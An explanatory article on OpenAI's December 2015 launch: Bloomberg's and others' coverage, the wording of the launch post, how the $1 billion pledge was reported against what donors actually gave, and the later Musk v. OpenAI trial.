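# Bloomberg's Coverage of OpenAI's Launch in December 2015, and the Reactions to It

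## What OpenAI announced on 11 December 2015

OpenAI, the American artificial intelligence company that makes ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit research laboratory. A group of researchers and technology investors announced it on Friday 11 December 2015, with $1 billion in promised donations and the stated aim of benefiting humanity as a whole. Jack Clark, who then covered artificial intelligence for Bloomberg, joined the laboratory eight months later.

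Press reports of the launch drew on one document, *Introducing OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2015), which OpenAI published on its website that day under the names of Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and "the OpenAI team". The post is well under a thousand words long, and OpenAI's backers had worried particularly about its first few lines. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, wrote to his co-chair Sam Altman on 8 December that the opening summary "will be what everyone reads and what the press mostly quotes", and the press did mostly quote it. The email became public during Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.

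OpenAI hardly existed when it was announced, so reporters in December were writing about its plans and a list of the people involved. The certificate of incorporation attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's registry of charities, is dated 8 December 2015, three days before the launch. The form gives 7 January 2016 as the day OpenAI first received assets, which fits Altman's recollection in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025) that the group did not officially get started until early January.

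### AI research in late 2015

The technique behind most of the excitement was deep learning, which means training many-layered neural networks on data instead of writing the rules by hand. Each layer takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes the result through a simple non-linear function. The weights start out random, so the network's first answers are useless. To train the network, a researcher runs an example through it, measures how far the answer is from the right one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many repetitions, the network can, for example, recognise a dog in a photograph.

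By 2015 the technology worked well enough to sell. *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center* (Higginbotham, 2015), published in Fortune on launch day, listed self-driving cars, facial recognition and online advertising as the uses readers might know.

Companies did much of the leading research. Google had two groups, Google Brain in California and DeepMind, a London laboratory it had bought in 2014. Facebook had opened its own laboratory in 2013, and Microsoft and the Chinese search company Baidu also employed well-known researchers. These firms could pay for large numbers of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do the arithmetic of training. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) includes a July 2017 email in which Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000 GPUs and Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000. OpenAI had 600 a year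 and a half after its launch.

The announcement came during the field's main annual conference, Neural Information Processing Systems (then NIPS, now NeurIPS), held in Montreal that week. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI*, whose reporter spent the week there, describes many researchers starting to think about the long-term effects of their work. One symposium covered ethical questions ranging from unemployment to human survival, but most of the programme presented new mathematical methods for improving machine learning. The article expresses doubt that deep learning alone would reach even a toddler's level of intelligence. NIPS was also a place to recruit. On the day of the launch, Altman told Musk by email that DeepMind had been "literally cornering people at NIPS" and was about to make large counteroffers to everyone who had agreed to join OpenAI.

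### The launch post, step by step

Brockman and Sutskever opened the post with OpenAI's goal of advancing "digital intelligence" in whatever way was "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", without needing to earn a financial return. They justified being a nonprofit in a single sentence, writing that research free of financial obligations can focus better on a positive human impact. They did not describe a board or explain who would judge what counts as a benefit, or how. Six months later, OpenAI (2016) wrote in *OpenAI technical goals* that it was still "working to solidify" its governance structure.

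Brockman and Sutskever then gave a short history of AI, which they called "surprising" on two counts. First, early researchers had expected to learn how to build human-level intelligence by writing a program that could master a task like chess. But chess programs succeeded by searching through a huge number of moves, a method that carried over to other problems much less than people had hoped. Second, deep learning, after decades outside the mainstream, began to beat older methods at recognising objects in images, translating text and transcribing speech, all with the same general approach. As signs of what might follow, Brockman and Sutskever linked to three press articles. Longterm Wiki's *Introducing OpenAI (Founding Announcement, December 2015)*, a copy of the post that preserves the link addresses, shows that these were a Wired UK piece on an algorithm that recreates paintings, a Guardian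 piece on Google's image-recognition network, and a Bloomberg feature about a "preschool for robots".

The announcement used researchers' misjudgments of chess and deep learning to argue that nobody can say with confidence when human-level AI will arrive, so it is sensible to have a suitable institution in place beforehand. It described human-level AI as systems that match people on "virtually every intellectual task" and treated this as the extreme case of a gradual process in which engineers keep "whittling away" at the limits of narrow systems. It gave no date for when this would happen. The two misjudgments support the claim that the timing is hard to predict, but they give no reason to think human-level AI is near, and the announcement did not claim that they do.

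They wanted there to be a *leading* research institution by then, one able to put "a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". The post assumes that a laboratory has to be at the front of the field to influence how things turn out, and that nonprofit status would keep its self-interest in check once it got there. Either assumption could be true, but the post doesn't argue for them.

OpenAI also made promises about publishing research, code and patents for anyone to use, but in softer terms than many readers would remember. Researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish" their work as papers, blog posts or code, but not required to. OpenAI would share its patents "(if any)" with the world, on unspecified terms. The certificate of incorporation is looser still, committing the corporation only to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". Higginbotham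 told Fortune's readers that OpenAI would make any advances publicly available. That was a fair reading of the announcement's spirit, and Altman put it just as strongly in an interview at the time, but the founders' written terms did not guarantee it.

### The people and the backers

The post ended with a list of names, which may have been the most informative part for researchers deciding whether to take the project seriously.

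| Role in the launch post | Names |
| --- | --- |
| Research director | Ilya Sutskever, a deep-learning researcher from Google |
| Chief technology officer | Greg Brockman, who had held the same post at the payments company Stripe |
| Co-chairs | Sam Altman, president of the start-up investor Y Combinator; Elon Musk |
| Other founding members | Trevor Blackwell, Vicki Cheung, Andrej Karpathy, Durk Kingma, John Schulman, Pamela Vagata, Wojciech Zaremba |
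| Advisers | Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine, who worked on robot learning; Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning; Alan Kay, a pioneer of personal computing; Vishal Sikka, chief executive of the Indian technology company Infosys |
| Backers | Altman, Brockman and Musk; Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn; Jessica Livingston, co-founder of Y Combinator; Peter Thiel, co-founder of PayPal; Amazon Web Services; Infosys; YC Research, Y Combinator's nonprofit research arm |

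Sutskever mattered most to the research community. He had helped build AlexNet, the image-recognition network that in 2012 persuaded much of the field that deep learning worked. His place was also the last to be settled. On launch day Musk was still asking whether he had given "a solid yes", and Altman replied that Sutskever had just given his word.

Three of the nine backers were officers of the new laboratory, and a fourth employed one of its advisers. People from Y Combinator were among the co-chairs, the founding members and the backers (Blackwell was another of the firm's co-founders). News reports mostly left out these connections and named the famous investors. *Tech titans pledge $1 bn for artificial intelligence research* (2015), from the news agency AFP, lists the backers as Musk, Altman, Hoffman and Thiel. OpenAI's post gives a single figure for all nine backers, $1 billion, with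 a warning that OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years.

### Safety in the launch post

Musk had publicly warned about the dangers of AI, and reporters connected the new laboratory with those warnings. MIT Technology Review introduced OpenAI as a practical response to fears about superintelligent machines, after much "hand-wringing" and little action. OpenAI's launch post has very little about these dangers.

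The announcement's main statement on risk is one sentence about human-level AI. Brockman and Sutskever wrote that it was hard to fathom how much such a technology could benefit society, and equally hard to imagine how much it could damage society "if built or used ...". The phrase covers two problems. A system could do something its makers never intended, or a person could put a working system to a harmful use. Brockman and Sutskever did not separate the two or propose research on either. They named no safety team, described no tests that a system would have to pass, and set no conditions under which OpenAI would hold a result back.

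Altman had proposed such a condition three weeks earlier, in an email to Musk on 20 November 2015 that OpenAI published in 2024. He planned to write into the bylaws that any technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity" would need the board's consent before release, and to refer to the rule in researchers' employment contracts. The launch post included none of this. The certificate of incorporation does not mention safety, and no section heading in the bylaws that OpenAI filed with California in 2017 concerns the release of technology.

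The founders' December 2015 post announced a purpose but did not describe a safety research programme, so anyone who reported one got it from another source. The omission is weak evidence of the founders' priorities, because Musk told Altman on 8 December that the whole point of the release was to attract talent, and a recruiting notice would not usually set out a research agenda. Safety also became more prominent soon afterwards. By June 2016, OpenAI was giving its mission as "to build safe AI" and to spread the benefits as widely and evenly as possible. Simon Willison, a programmer who traced the wording of the mission through OpenAI's tax filings, found similar language in the first of them, for 2016, which said the laboratory wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology".

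### Two versions of one sentence

The post on OpenAI's website today contains no form of the word "safe". Copies from 2015 contain exactly one.

The difference is in the second paragraph of the current page, in the sentence giving OpenAI's belief that AI should be an extension of individual human wills. The sentence now calls for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". In December 2015 it ended "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The older wording made safety a limit on distribution, so the principle did not call for spreading a technology further if that would be dangerous. The only limit in the newer wording is what is possible. The word "safely" came with no test and would not have bound OpenAI to much, but it was the only qualification of its kind in the post.

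The longer version is almost certainly authentic. On launch day, Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced the full text for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, and labelled it a press release. *Introducing OpenAI*, a blog post by Durusau (2015) time-stamped 11:55 that night, copied the text "from the webpage". Both copies include the phrase "as is possible safely". So do the AFP report of 12 December and the MIT Technology Review article, whose writer also quoted from the website.

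OpenAI probably made the change within six days of publishing the page, but the exact date is harder to settle. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a long essay against OpenAI's plan, has the shorter form of the sentence on 17 December. The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* (2015) has it too, and two writers are unlikely to have misquoted the sentence in the same way and both arrived at the wording OpenAI uses now. The Kurzweil Library's item is dated 11 December, so both versions were in circulation that day, unless its editors wrote it later and filed it under the date of the event. Future Timeline's *OpenAI* (2015) still has "safely" on 16 December, which is evidence for a later change, though its writer may have copied the passage days before.

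It is unknown why OpenAI removed the word "safely" soon after the launch. The change may have been stylistic or a policy decision, and the surviving texts are consistent with both. The drafts that Musk and Altman exchanged on 8 December have "as broadly as possible" without "safely", so someone added the word in the last three days before the launch. Neither draft explains the addition. OpenAI has also made other small changes to the page. The 2015 copies end with the Twitter name @open_ai and an email address, while the current page has @OpenAI and no address.

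In a later and better-known edit, OpenAI removed the same word, "safely", from the mission statement in its American tax filings. According to an account carried by the Fletcher School at Tufts University, the form for 2022 gave the company's mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity", but the version filed in late 2025 omitted "safely".

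## Jack Clark's reporting for Bloomberg

Clark wrote Bloomberg's report on the launch and interviewed Musk for it. By Monday 14 December, two specialist news sites had relayed the report. MacDailyNews' *Elon Musk forms ‘OpenAI,’ an artificial intelligence nonprofit dedicated to saving humanity* (2015) quoted three long passages for Apple users, and Telecompaper's *Musk, Thiel launch USD 1 bln OpenAI research non-profit* (2015) summarised the report for the telecoms industry.

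### The report on the launch

Clark began with the competition. He wrote that Musk, Thiel and other entrepreneurs were betting that talented researchers with enough freedom and money could match the AI systems of Google, Facebook and Microsoft. His next sentence was "Along the way, they'd like to save humanity from oblivion." OpenAI's announcement began with the benefit to humanity and named no competitor. Clark's opening was closer to how Musk talked in private. In an email that afternoon, included in *OpenAI Email Archives*, Musk told the new team they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin".

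The line about oblivion reads as a dry joke, but MacDailyNews used it in its headline as a plain description of OpenAI's purpose.

Musk talked to Clark about the danger of AI. In autumn 2014 he had compared developing it to "summoning the demon", and he now said that "if you're going to summon anything, make sure it's good". He had first warned against the attempt, but now accepted it and asked for a good result. He described OpenAI's goal as finding actions that would raise the probability of a better future, and said he wanted no "negative surprises". Neither the launch post nor any of his remarks that the two sites carried gave a method for getting a good result.

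Clark wrote that the backers had committed "significant" amounts, and he quoted Musk's clarification, "Think of it as at least a billion." By the Monday after the launch, Telecompaper had summarized Clark's report and written that at least $1 billion "has been invested", misreporting the commitment as a payment.

When Clark also asked how the laboratory would work, Brockman said that "real breakthroughs in research are serendipitous", so the best approach was to gather accomplished people and leave them free to pick new problems. In Business Insider's *We talked to the tech chief of Elon Musk's new company*, he likewise said that nobody can rush a breakthrough. This unpredictability is a reason to hire people before settling on a research plan, and OpenAI had published no plan. It does not explain why the breakthroughs would come to OpenAI rather than Google, which had many more accomplished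 people. Wojciech Zaremba, a founding researcher, gave Clark a different reason for the project. He thought the group's openness could balance the narrower interests of researchers at companies.

Clark described the researchers' earlier work, while other reports focused on the famous investors. Some had built robots that learn a task from human demonstrations, and others had written software that improves its own code to solve new problems. At Google, Sutskever had worked on the research behind Smart Reply, which drafts email replies.

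The reaction Clark quoted came from Pieter Abbeel, a robotics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who said, "This collection of people is stunning". Clark told readers that Abbeel was an adviser to OpenAI, but the tie was closer than that might suggest. OpenAI later wrote in a staffing notice, *Welcome Pieter and Shivon*, that Abbeel had been advising it since before it existed and was taking leave from Berkeley to join full-time. His praise is good evidence that the recruits impressed a leading roboticist, but it doesn't show what researchers with no part in the project thought.

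Some readers who saw the report through MacDailyNews were less impressed. The site's editors added a joke about Skynet, the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. One commenter suspected "some kind of scam" and guessed that Musk was worried about cheap driverless cars. The same person thought machines would never decide to get rid of people, and that the real danger was that they would leave people with nothing to do. Another complained that nobody had mentioned Altman. MacDailyNews probably left him out of its selection from Clark's report, since Telecompaper, working from the same report, named him as co-chairman.

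### The field three days earlier

On 8 December, as the NIPS conference was getting under way in Montreal, Clark (2015) explained why the field was suddenly moving so fast in *Why 2015 Was a Breakthrough Year in Artificial Intelligence*. The article prepared Bloomberg's readers for the news of OpenAI's launch, though Clark gave no sign that he knew it was coming.

Clark's explanation was mostly about cost. Cloud computing, in which customers rent processors over the internet, had made the computation needed for training cheaper, large datasets had become easier to find, and programmers could get the software tools for little or nothing. As a result, neural networks had gone from prohibitively expensive to relatively cheap. This helps explain why a new laboratory could hope to compete, although companies that owned far more computing power still had an advantage.

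Clark also reported that Google, Facebook and Microsoft each ran an AI laboratory and published much of its research for academics to build on. Three days later, OpenAI's founders offered openness as one way they would differ. Clark's account makes the contrast look smaller than Zaremba's remark suggests. There could still be a real difference, because a company could publish its papers while withholding its code, data or most valuable results.

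Clark used six charts as evidence of progress. One tracked how often computers mislabel photographs. By 2015, the error rate was about 5 percent for systems built on the same approach as AlexNet, whose whole University of Toronto team Google had hired. Clark called that rate roughly on par with a person's.

The comparison is fair for that test, but the test is peculiar. Under the usual scoring, an answer was right if the correct label was among the program's five best guesses, and the labels included more than a hundred breeds of dog. Most people can't tell that many breeds apart, and a person who fails to name a terrier still understands far more of the scene than the program does. The result showed that computers had become very good at sorting photographs into fixed categories, but not that they could see as people do.

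Clark used other charts to show companies adopting deep learning. Google had gone from sporadic use of it in 2012 to thousands of projects in 2015. CrowdFlower, which sold structured data to companies, reported a sharp rise in requests for data to use in AI research. These figures measure how much companies were spending and trying rather than how well the systems worked, and the firms had an interest in showing rapid growth. But Clark also listed working products and prototypes. Facebook had software that described pictures to blind people, Microsoft had a version of Skype that translated between languages, and the Japanese company Preferred Networks was developing AI for Fanuc's industrial robots.

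Clark wrote about using video games to train AI programs. A researcher lets the program explore a simplified world and records the results. That year, Google's researchers had reached the cover of *Nature* with a system that mastered old Atari games without instructions. Clark thought similar software might help computers learn medical diagnosis or environmental science more quickly. That is a bigger step than his one sentence on it suggests. A game gives a score after every attempt and can easily be restarted thousands of times, but a doctor may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right and can't start over with the same patient.

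Jeff Dean, a senior fellow at Google, told Clark that the moment was like the point in evolution when animals first had eyes. Computers used to see badly, he said, and "now they're starting to open their eyes". The comparison suggests that one new ability can make many new ways of living possible, as sight did for animals. But Dean was talking about perception. He did not tell Clark that computers were starting to understand what they saw, and his comparison doesn't indicate how soon they might.

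Clark did not discuss any risks in the article, whether from accidents, misuse, lost jobs or superintelligent machines. Most editors would not expect them in a short end-of-year survey built around charts, so the omission is little evidence of what Clark thought. Still, readers of both pieces read about technical progress on Tuesday and oblivion a few days later, with no explanation of how one might lead to the other.

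### Brett, the robot in the launch post

Clark also wrote the "preschool for robots" feature that the founders linked to in the launch post. It was about a robot called Brett, and OpenAI offered it as a sign of what it might be like for computers "to experience the world".

The name stands for Berkeley Robot for the Elimination of Tedious Tasks. *Here's why researchers are sending robots to preschool* (Addady, 2015) summarised the feature for Fortune on 3 September. Researchers at Berkeley had set up a kind of preschool for the robot, its only pupil, with Lego bricks and model planes. Many factory robots can do only one task and shut down when they encounter a problem outside that task. The researchers wanted a robot that would work out a new solution.

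The Berkeley project combined deep learning with reinforcement learning. A deep learning neural network helped the robot make sense of its surroundings and its own mechanical limbs. In reinforcement learning, the robot attempts a task, the software scores the attempt, and the program is adjusted to make high-scoring movements more likely on the next try. In the passage quoted in Afflictor's *That’s Been The Holy Grail Of Robotics*, Clark noted that companies already used deep learning to recognise images and speech, that many factory robots already used reinforcement learning, and that programmers had tried the combination in software. But researchers who knew the project told him that nobody had joined the two so tightly in one robot. Carlos Guestrin, a professor at the University of Washington who also ran an AI start-up, called this the "holy grail of robotics".

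John Schulman became a founding member of OpenAI while finishing his doctorate at Berkeley. He later told the university's Kara Manke in an interview that his early robotics projects had needed so much engineering for each demonstration that he doubted the methods would ever do anything sophisticated in the real world. Deep learning systems, trained on large amounts of data, seemed sturdier, and he concluded that reinforcement learning was the way to apply deep learning to robots.

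Clark's feature also reported a much bolder claim from Gill Pratt, who ran robotics research at DARPA, the American military's research agency. Pratt believed such advances put the world on the cusp of an explosion in AI and robotics, with machines becoming able to do anything people can do, "including thinking". Three months later, the founders of OpenAI were more cautious and declined to say when human-level AI might arrive. Brett's ability to learn to handle toys is good evidence that trial and error can replace some hand-written instructions, but Pratt's forecast about thinking machines needed much more support than that.

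Clark's description also makes the launch post's phrase "to experience the world" easier to judge. Brett had sensors, a record of its attempts and a way of improving on them, so it learned from experience in the everyday sense. The phrase could also suggest that a machine has feelings or an inner life, but the experiment did not test whether Brett felt anything.

Brett also had a connection to OpenAI that the founders did not mention in the launch post. Abbeel led the Berkeley group that trained the robot, and Sergey Levine was a researcher in it. The post names both men as advisers, some way below the link. The founders were giving an example of progress in the whole field, but they chose the work of their own advisers. That did not make the research any worse, and so few people worked on deep learning for robots in 2015 that such overlaps were likely.

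### From Bloomberg to OpenAI

On 16 August 2016 Clark announced on Twitter that he was joining OpenAI because AI was "tremendously important". He added that the laboratory could do "immense good for the world" and make scientific breakthroughs as a by-product. According to Business Insider's *A Bloomberg tech journalist is leaving to join Elon Musk's $1 billion* (2016), he had been at Bloomberg since 2014, covering Google, AI and Amazon Web Services, and he planned to study machine learning and drive tractors in England before starting. His title was strategy and communications director, and OpenAI's announcement of the appointment described his work as community outreach, policy, communications and strategy.

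In *An Employee Told Me He Was Quitting to Join OpenAI in 2016*, Clark's editor, Barr (2025), recalled telling him on a bench overlooking San Francisco Bay that joining OpenAI was a terrible idea. OpenAI was obscure and seemed to have little direction, and Barr could see no way for it to pay its bills except by asking Musk for more money. He admitted that he also selfishly wanted Clark to keep covering Google and AI. Barr remembered that Clark was already obsessed with AI in 2015, when few people were thinking about it, and told colleagues who wanted better stories to "just read the research papers".

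Some of those papers were about safety. Clark met Dario Amodei, then a researcher, at a conference in 2015 and tried to interview him. He later wrote a story about "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper on accidents in machine-learning systems. Amodei was one of its main co-authors. OpenAI announced in the same notice that both men had joined. Clark stayed for more than four years and became policy director. He left in 2020 and was one of the seven co-founders of Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor that Amodei runs. He has also written Import AI, a newsletter that many researchers follow.

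Because Clark later joined OpenAI, readers may suspect that his earlier coverage of it was favourable for that reason. There is no known evidence of an arrangement in 2015. He joined eight months after the launch, and the messages between Altman and Musk from December 2015 in *OpenAI Email Archives* mention neither Clark nor Bloomberg. That omission is weak evidence, because lawyers and OpenAI chose which emails to release. The dates are stronger evidence, because Clark was writing enthusiastically about deep learning in September 2015, before OpenAI had a name, and the prospect of a job there cannot have caused that. The same enthusiasm probably explains both his articles and his career.

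The influence of Clark's reporting on OpenAI is easier to document. The founders linked to the Brett feature on their first day, and when they hired Clark, they listed his work on "reinforcement learning for robots", very likely the same feature, among his credentials. They had also welcomed Shivon Zilis, a partner at Bloomberg's venture capital fund, Bloomberg Beta, in the same notice as Abbeel. No known evidence links the fund to the newsroom's coverage.

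Clark's sources in December 2015 are a better reason to read his reporting cautiously than his later job is. MacDailyNews and Telecompaper quoted Musk, Brockman, Zaremba and Abbeel from his launch report, and all four belonged to OpenAI or advised it.

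## The billion-dollar pledge and how industry read it

Musk told Clark to think of the money behind OpenAI as at least a billion dollars. By March 2024, donors had given the nonprofit roughly $135 million. Reporters in December 2015 could not have known how much donors would give, but OpenAI had told them how to interpret the billion-dollar figure. Within days, some of them were leaving that explanation out.

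### From "committed" to "spend"

Brockman and Sutskever wrote that the backers "have committed $1 billion", and warned that OpenAI would spend only "a tiny fraction" of it at first. They gave no schedule or conditions for the promised money, so readers could not work out how much OpenAI already had.

AFP stayed closest to this, writing "pledged" and quoting the warning in *Tech titans pledge $1 bn for artificial intelligence research*. The Kurzweil Library wrote "committing" and kept the warning too. So did Popular Science's *New ‘OpenAI’ Artificial Intelligence Group Formed By Elon Musk, Peter Thiel*, though it called the money a "billion dollar seed", which sounds as if OpenAI already had it. In her launch-day report for Fortune, Higginbotham wrote that technology giants would "invest" $1 billion. A few lines later she called the same sum "donated" and added that OpenAI would spend little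 of it soon. Unlike an investor, who expects a return, a donor to a nonprofit gets no shares or profit.

Other reports left out the warning that OpenAI planned to spend slowly. On 13 December, the headline of SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk and others spend $1B on establishing not-for-profit artificial intelligence firm* (2015) described the backers as already spending the billion. The next day, a Fortune newsletter (2015) reported that the founders had promised to "spend up to $1 billion". *Here’s Why Elon Musk and Everyone Else Is Betting Big on AI* (Higginbotham, 2015) returned to the word "committed" on 16 December but still omitted the warning. *Inside OpenAI* (Fan, 2015), an interview for the website Singularity Hub, described "a billion dollars in initial funding".

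Readers could also easily mistake who had pledged the money. Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence is for all*, an Indian newspaper report about Infosys and its chief executive, Vishal Sikka, has the subheading "Commits $1 billion for OpenAI", which would make anyone skimming it think Infosys had promised the whole sum. Sikka recalled in Business Today's *What did he see?* (2026) that Infosys gave "$3 million or something like that".

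Bloomberg made a similar mistake about Musk a decade later. Bloomberg Government's trial report, *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*, says OpenAI announced in 2015 that Musk had committed to giving as much as $1 billion. The founders had credited that sum to all the backers together, but Bloomberg's version is close to what Musk had promised in private.

### Where the figure came from

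Altman and Brockman initially planned to raise $100 million, according to *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024), the company's public reply to a lawsuit from Musk. On 22 November 2015 Brockman sent Musk an early draft of the launch post. Musk replied that evening that they needed "a much bigger number than $100M to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook, according to the email reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives*. He suggested announcing a $1 billion funding commitment. "This is real," he wrote. "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide."

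So Musk picked the number for how it would sound next to his competitors' spending, not from a budget. The warning about a "tiny fraction" suggests that the founders had no near-term use for so much money. The pledge could still have been serious, since Musk offered to guarantee it, he was rich enough to do so, and his colleagues had reason to believe him.

The founders' launch post didn't mention the guarantee, which was probably the most important fact about OpenAI's finances. If one man guaranteed most of the billion, then most of it depended on his staying happy with the project. The guarantee became public in March 2024, when OpenAI published the email and Fortune (2024) and others reported it.

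### What the donors paid

In the same 2024 post, OpenAI said Musk had donated less than $45 million and other donors more than $90 million. Musk later gave a slightly lower figure for his own donations under oath.

| Sum | What it is | Share of $1 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $100 million | Altman and Brockman's original target | 10% |
| About $38 million | Musk's payments, according to his testimony | 3.8% |
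| Less than $45 million | Musk's payments, according to OpenAI | Under 4.5% |
| More than $90 million | All other donors, according to OpenAI | Over 9% |
| About $135 million | All donors, if OpenAI's two figures are near the true ones | About 13.5% |

Total donations were much closer to the original target than to the announced one. If the others gave $90 million, Musk would have owed about $910 million under his guarantee, and he paid less than a twentieth of that.

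In his defence, the launch post set no deadline, and OpenAI was too small at first to use a billion dollars. As late as July 2017, Sutskever estimated that going from 600 GPUs to 5,000 would cost $12 million, plus $5 million to $6 million for a year of running costs. By then the founders had also concluded that building human-level AI would take billions of dollars a year, which they did not expect to raise as a nonprofit. They and Musk discussed setting up a for-profit company but could not agree on who would control it. Musk left in February 2018.

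OpenAI says that during those talks, in late 2017, Musk withheld his funding and Reid Hoffman covered salaries and operations until the gap closed. This is good evidence that the billion was never available to draw on, since a laboratory with a billion dollars would not have needed the help. OpenAI was Musk's opponent in court when it published this account, so it had a motive to make him look unreliable, but the account also reflects rather poorly on OpenAI's original announcement.

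### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued OpenAI in March 2024, claiming that it had betrayed its nonprofit mission by becoming a business, and refiled the case in federal court a few months later. The trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026 added sworn testimony about the money.

Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports Musk's testimony that he had given roughly $38 million in quarterly donations and rent for OpenAI's offices. His money manager, Jared Birchall, described quarterly payments of $5 million that lasted about a year, Courthouse News reported. Those payments would total around $20 million, with rent and other gifts making up the rest of the $38 million. OpenAI's lawyer pressed Musk on the difference between these sums and the $1 billion pledge. Bloomberg Government also noted that Musk had claimed in a 2023 post on X to have donated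 $100 million, more than twice the amount he later gave in testimony.

Local News Matters reported that Louis Dudney, a forensic accountant, traced Musk's donations and testified that OpenAI had used all of them for the nonprofit's mission. This testimony helped OpenAI because Musk was complaining about what happened to his donations, but it doesn't show whether he owed more.

On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding the same day, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, explains that the time limit for suing was three years and that the jury did not rule on the merits. The verdict therefore doesn't settle whether OpenAI broke its founding promises.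 PBS reports that Musk called it a "terrible precedent" and vowed to appeal.

SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026) names OpenAI Group PBC as the defendant. The original nonprofit controls this company, which is a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose).

### A recruiting notice

In December 2015 Ben Thompson, who analyses technology companies in his newsletter, wrote in Stratechery (2015) that OpenAI had launched with "high minded talk" but was best understood "through the lens of business". Higginbotham reported his argument in Fortune. Thompson had noticed the last sentence of the launch post's introduction, "We hope this is what matters most to the best in the field," and thought the whole announcement could be read as a job advertisement aimed at researchers.

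The analyst was right to read the sentence as a job advertisement. Its purpose was more obvious in the draft that Musk emailed to Altman on 8 December, where it came straight after an admission that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer". By launch day the founders had replaced the remark about pay with "the work is difficult".

OpenAI's salaries were low by the standards of the best-paid people in the field, but not every founding researcher gave up much to join. In February 2016 Brockman sent Musk a summary of what OpenAI and its rivals were offering. OpenAI had first offered its founding researchers $175,000 a year each, plus a small stake in Y Combinator's start-ups. The day after the launch, with DeepMind preparing counteroffers, it raised each salary by $100,000 and asked the researchers to promise to ignore other bids. Zaremba had turned down around $1.25 million a year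 from Facebook. Schulman gave up little or nothing, since DeepMind had offered him $250,000 and he thought he could get $300,000. These are Brockman's second-hand figures, and he noted that Facebook had made the Zaremba offer only verbally.

OpenAI could not outbid Google or Facebook for someone like Zaremba, so it needed to offer something they didn't, and openness was part of that. Sutskever told his colleagues in January 2016 that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy" for recruitment, at least in the short term. Higginbotham wrote that Facebook released code partly to keep its "civic-minded engineers happy". She also reported that Apple was struggling to hire AI experts, in part because it didn't want to share results. Brockman had heard that Apple was offering $550,000 in cash, and he didn't think "anyone good" was accepting.

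The emails support Thompson's reading of the announcement more strongly than his reading of the project. In May 2015, more than six months before there was anything to advertise, Altman proposed to Musk a laboratory whose technology would belong to the world through "some sort of nonprofit". He wanted someone other than Google to develop AI first. He also wanted the researchers to have "startup-like compensation" if it worked, so his original email contained both the idealism and the hiring plan. When Musk suggested in November that an ordinary company alongside a nonprofit would be better, Altman and Brockman kept to the nonprofit, which made it harder to pay people in shares.

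Thompson and Allworth offered a subtler business reading on their podcast, *Exponent*. They asked whether OpenAI's mission was just a "strategy credit", Thompson's term for a decision that makes an organisation look good but requires little sacrifice because of its existing position. Openness fit that description in 2015 because OpenAI had no products or advertising business to protect, so it had less to lose than Google by giving its research away.

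### Who would have the data

Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning, had chaired the NIPS conference that OpenAI chose for its launch, but he was not involved in the laboratory. He wrote that its first hires were "of the highest quality" and that researchers were excited about it. His account is better evidence of how the field reacted than the praise Clark got from Abbeel, who was advising OpenAI. But Lawrence thought that publishing algorithms would achieve less than people expected.

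In The Guardian's *OpenAI won't benefit humanity without data-sharing* (2015), Lawrence compared machine learning to baking, with the algorithm as the recipe, the data as the ingredients and the companies' huge computing centres as the ovens. An algorithm is no use without data. He argued that this was probably why Google and Facebook had shared their methods so freely, since their real value was in the data they held about everyone. Much of the machine learning that earned them money applied fairly simple algorithms to enormous amounts of data. To open the benefits of AI to all, OpenAI would have to help everyone get good data, which he expected to be harder than sharing code. Lawrence had founded an Open Data Science Initiative the year before, so he had an interest in the subject. He did not discuss privacy, which is a good reason for Facebook not to publish its users' data.

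Two days later Altman gave Fortune a partial answer. He told Higginbotham that OpenAI's researchers would have access to data from Tesla, and that he would work to get them data from the start-ups Y Combinator funded. Higginbotham thought Tesla's driving data might be enough to tempt a researcher away from Google. Altman's plan addressed Lawrence's worry about where OpenAI would get its data, but it did not help anyone else, because he was offering the data to OpenAI's own staff. If OpenAI published its algorithms but trained them on private data from its chairmen's companies, it would be open in about the same way as Google.

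Altman added that there were "plenty of publicly available data sets on the Internet", which turned out to matter more, because OpenAI later trained its language models largely on text from the web. In the meantime it worked on video games and simulated robots, where a program can produce its own data by playing against itself. Sutskever's updates to Musk in 2017 are mostly about the shortage of computing power. Lawrence had named both data and large computing facilities as constraints, but he gave most of his article to data, which held OpenAI back less in its early years.

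### What companies stood to gain

Sikka, who had studied AI as a graduate student, explained Infosys's donation on his blog the day after the launch. He wrote that people kept asking him why an Indian software-services company was involved. Infosys had more than 150,000 software engineers, and he expected AI to automate much of their work maintaining and checking other companies' systems. He also called the gift part of Infosys's tradition of supporting science, and wrote that he had been saddened to hear Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, lament AI's lack of progress. According to Sikka, Altman had asked whether he would mind if the laboratory's results went to everyone, and was surprised when Sikka said he would support the laboratory only on that condition.

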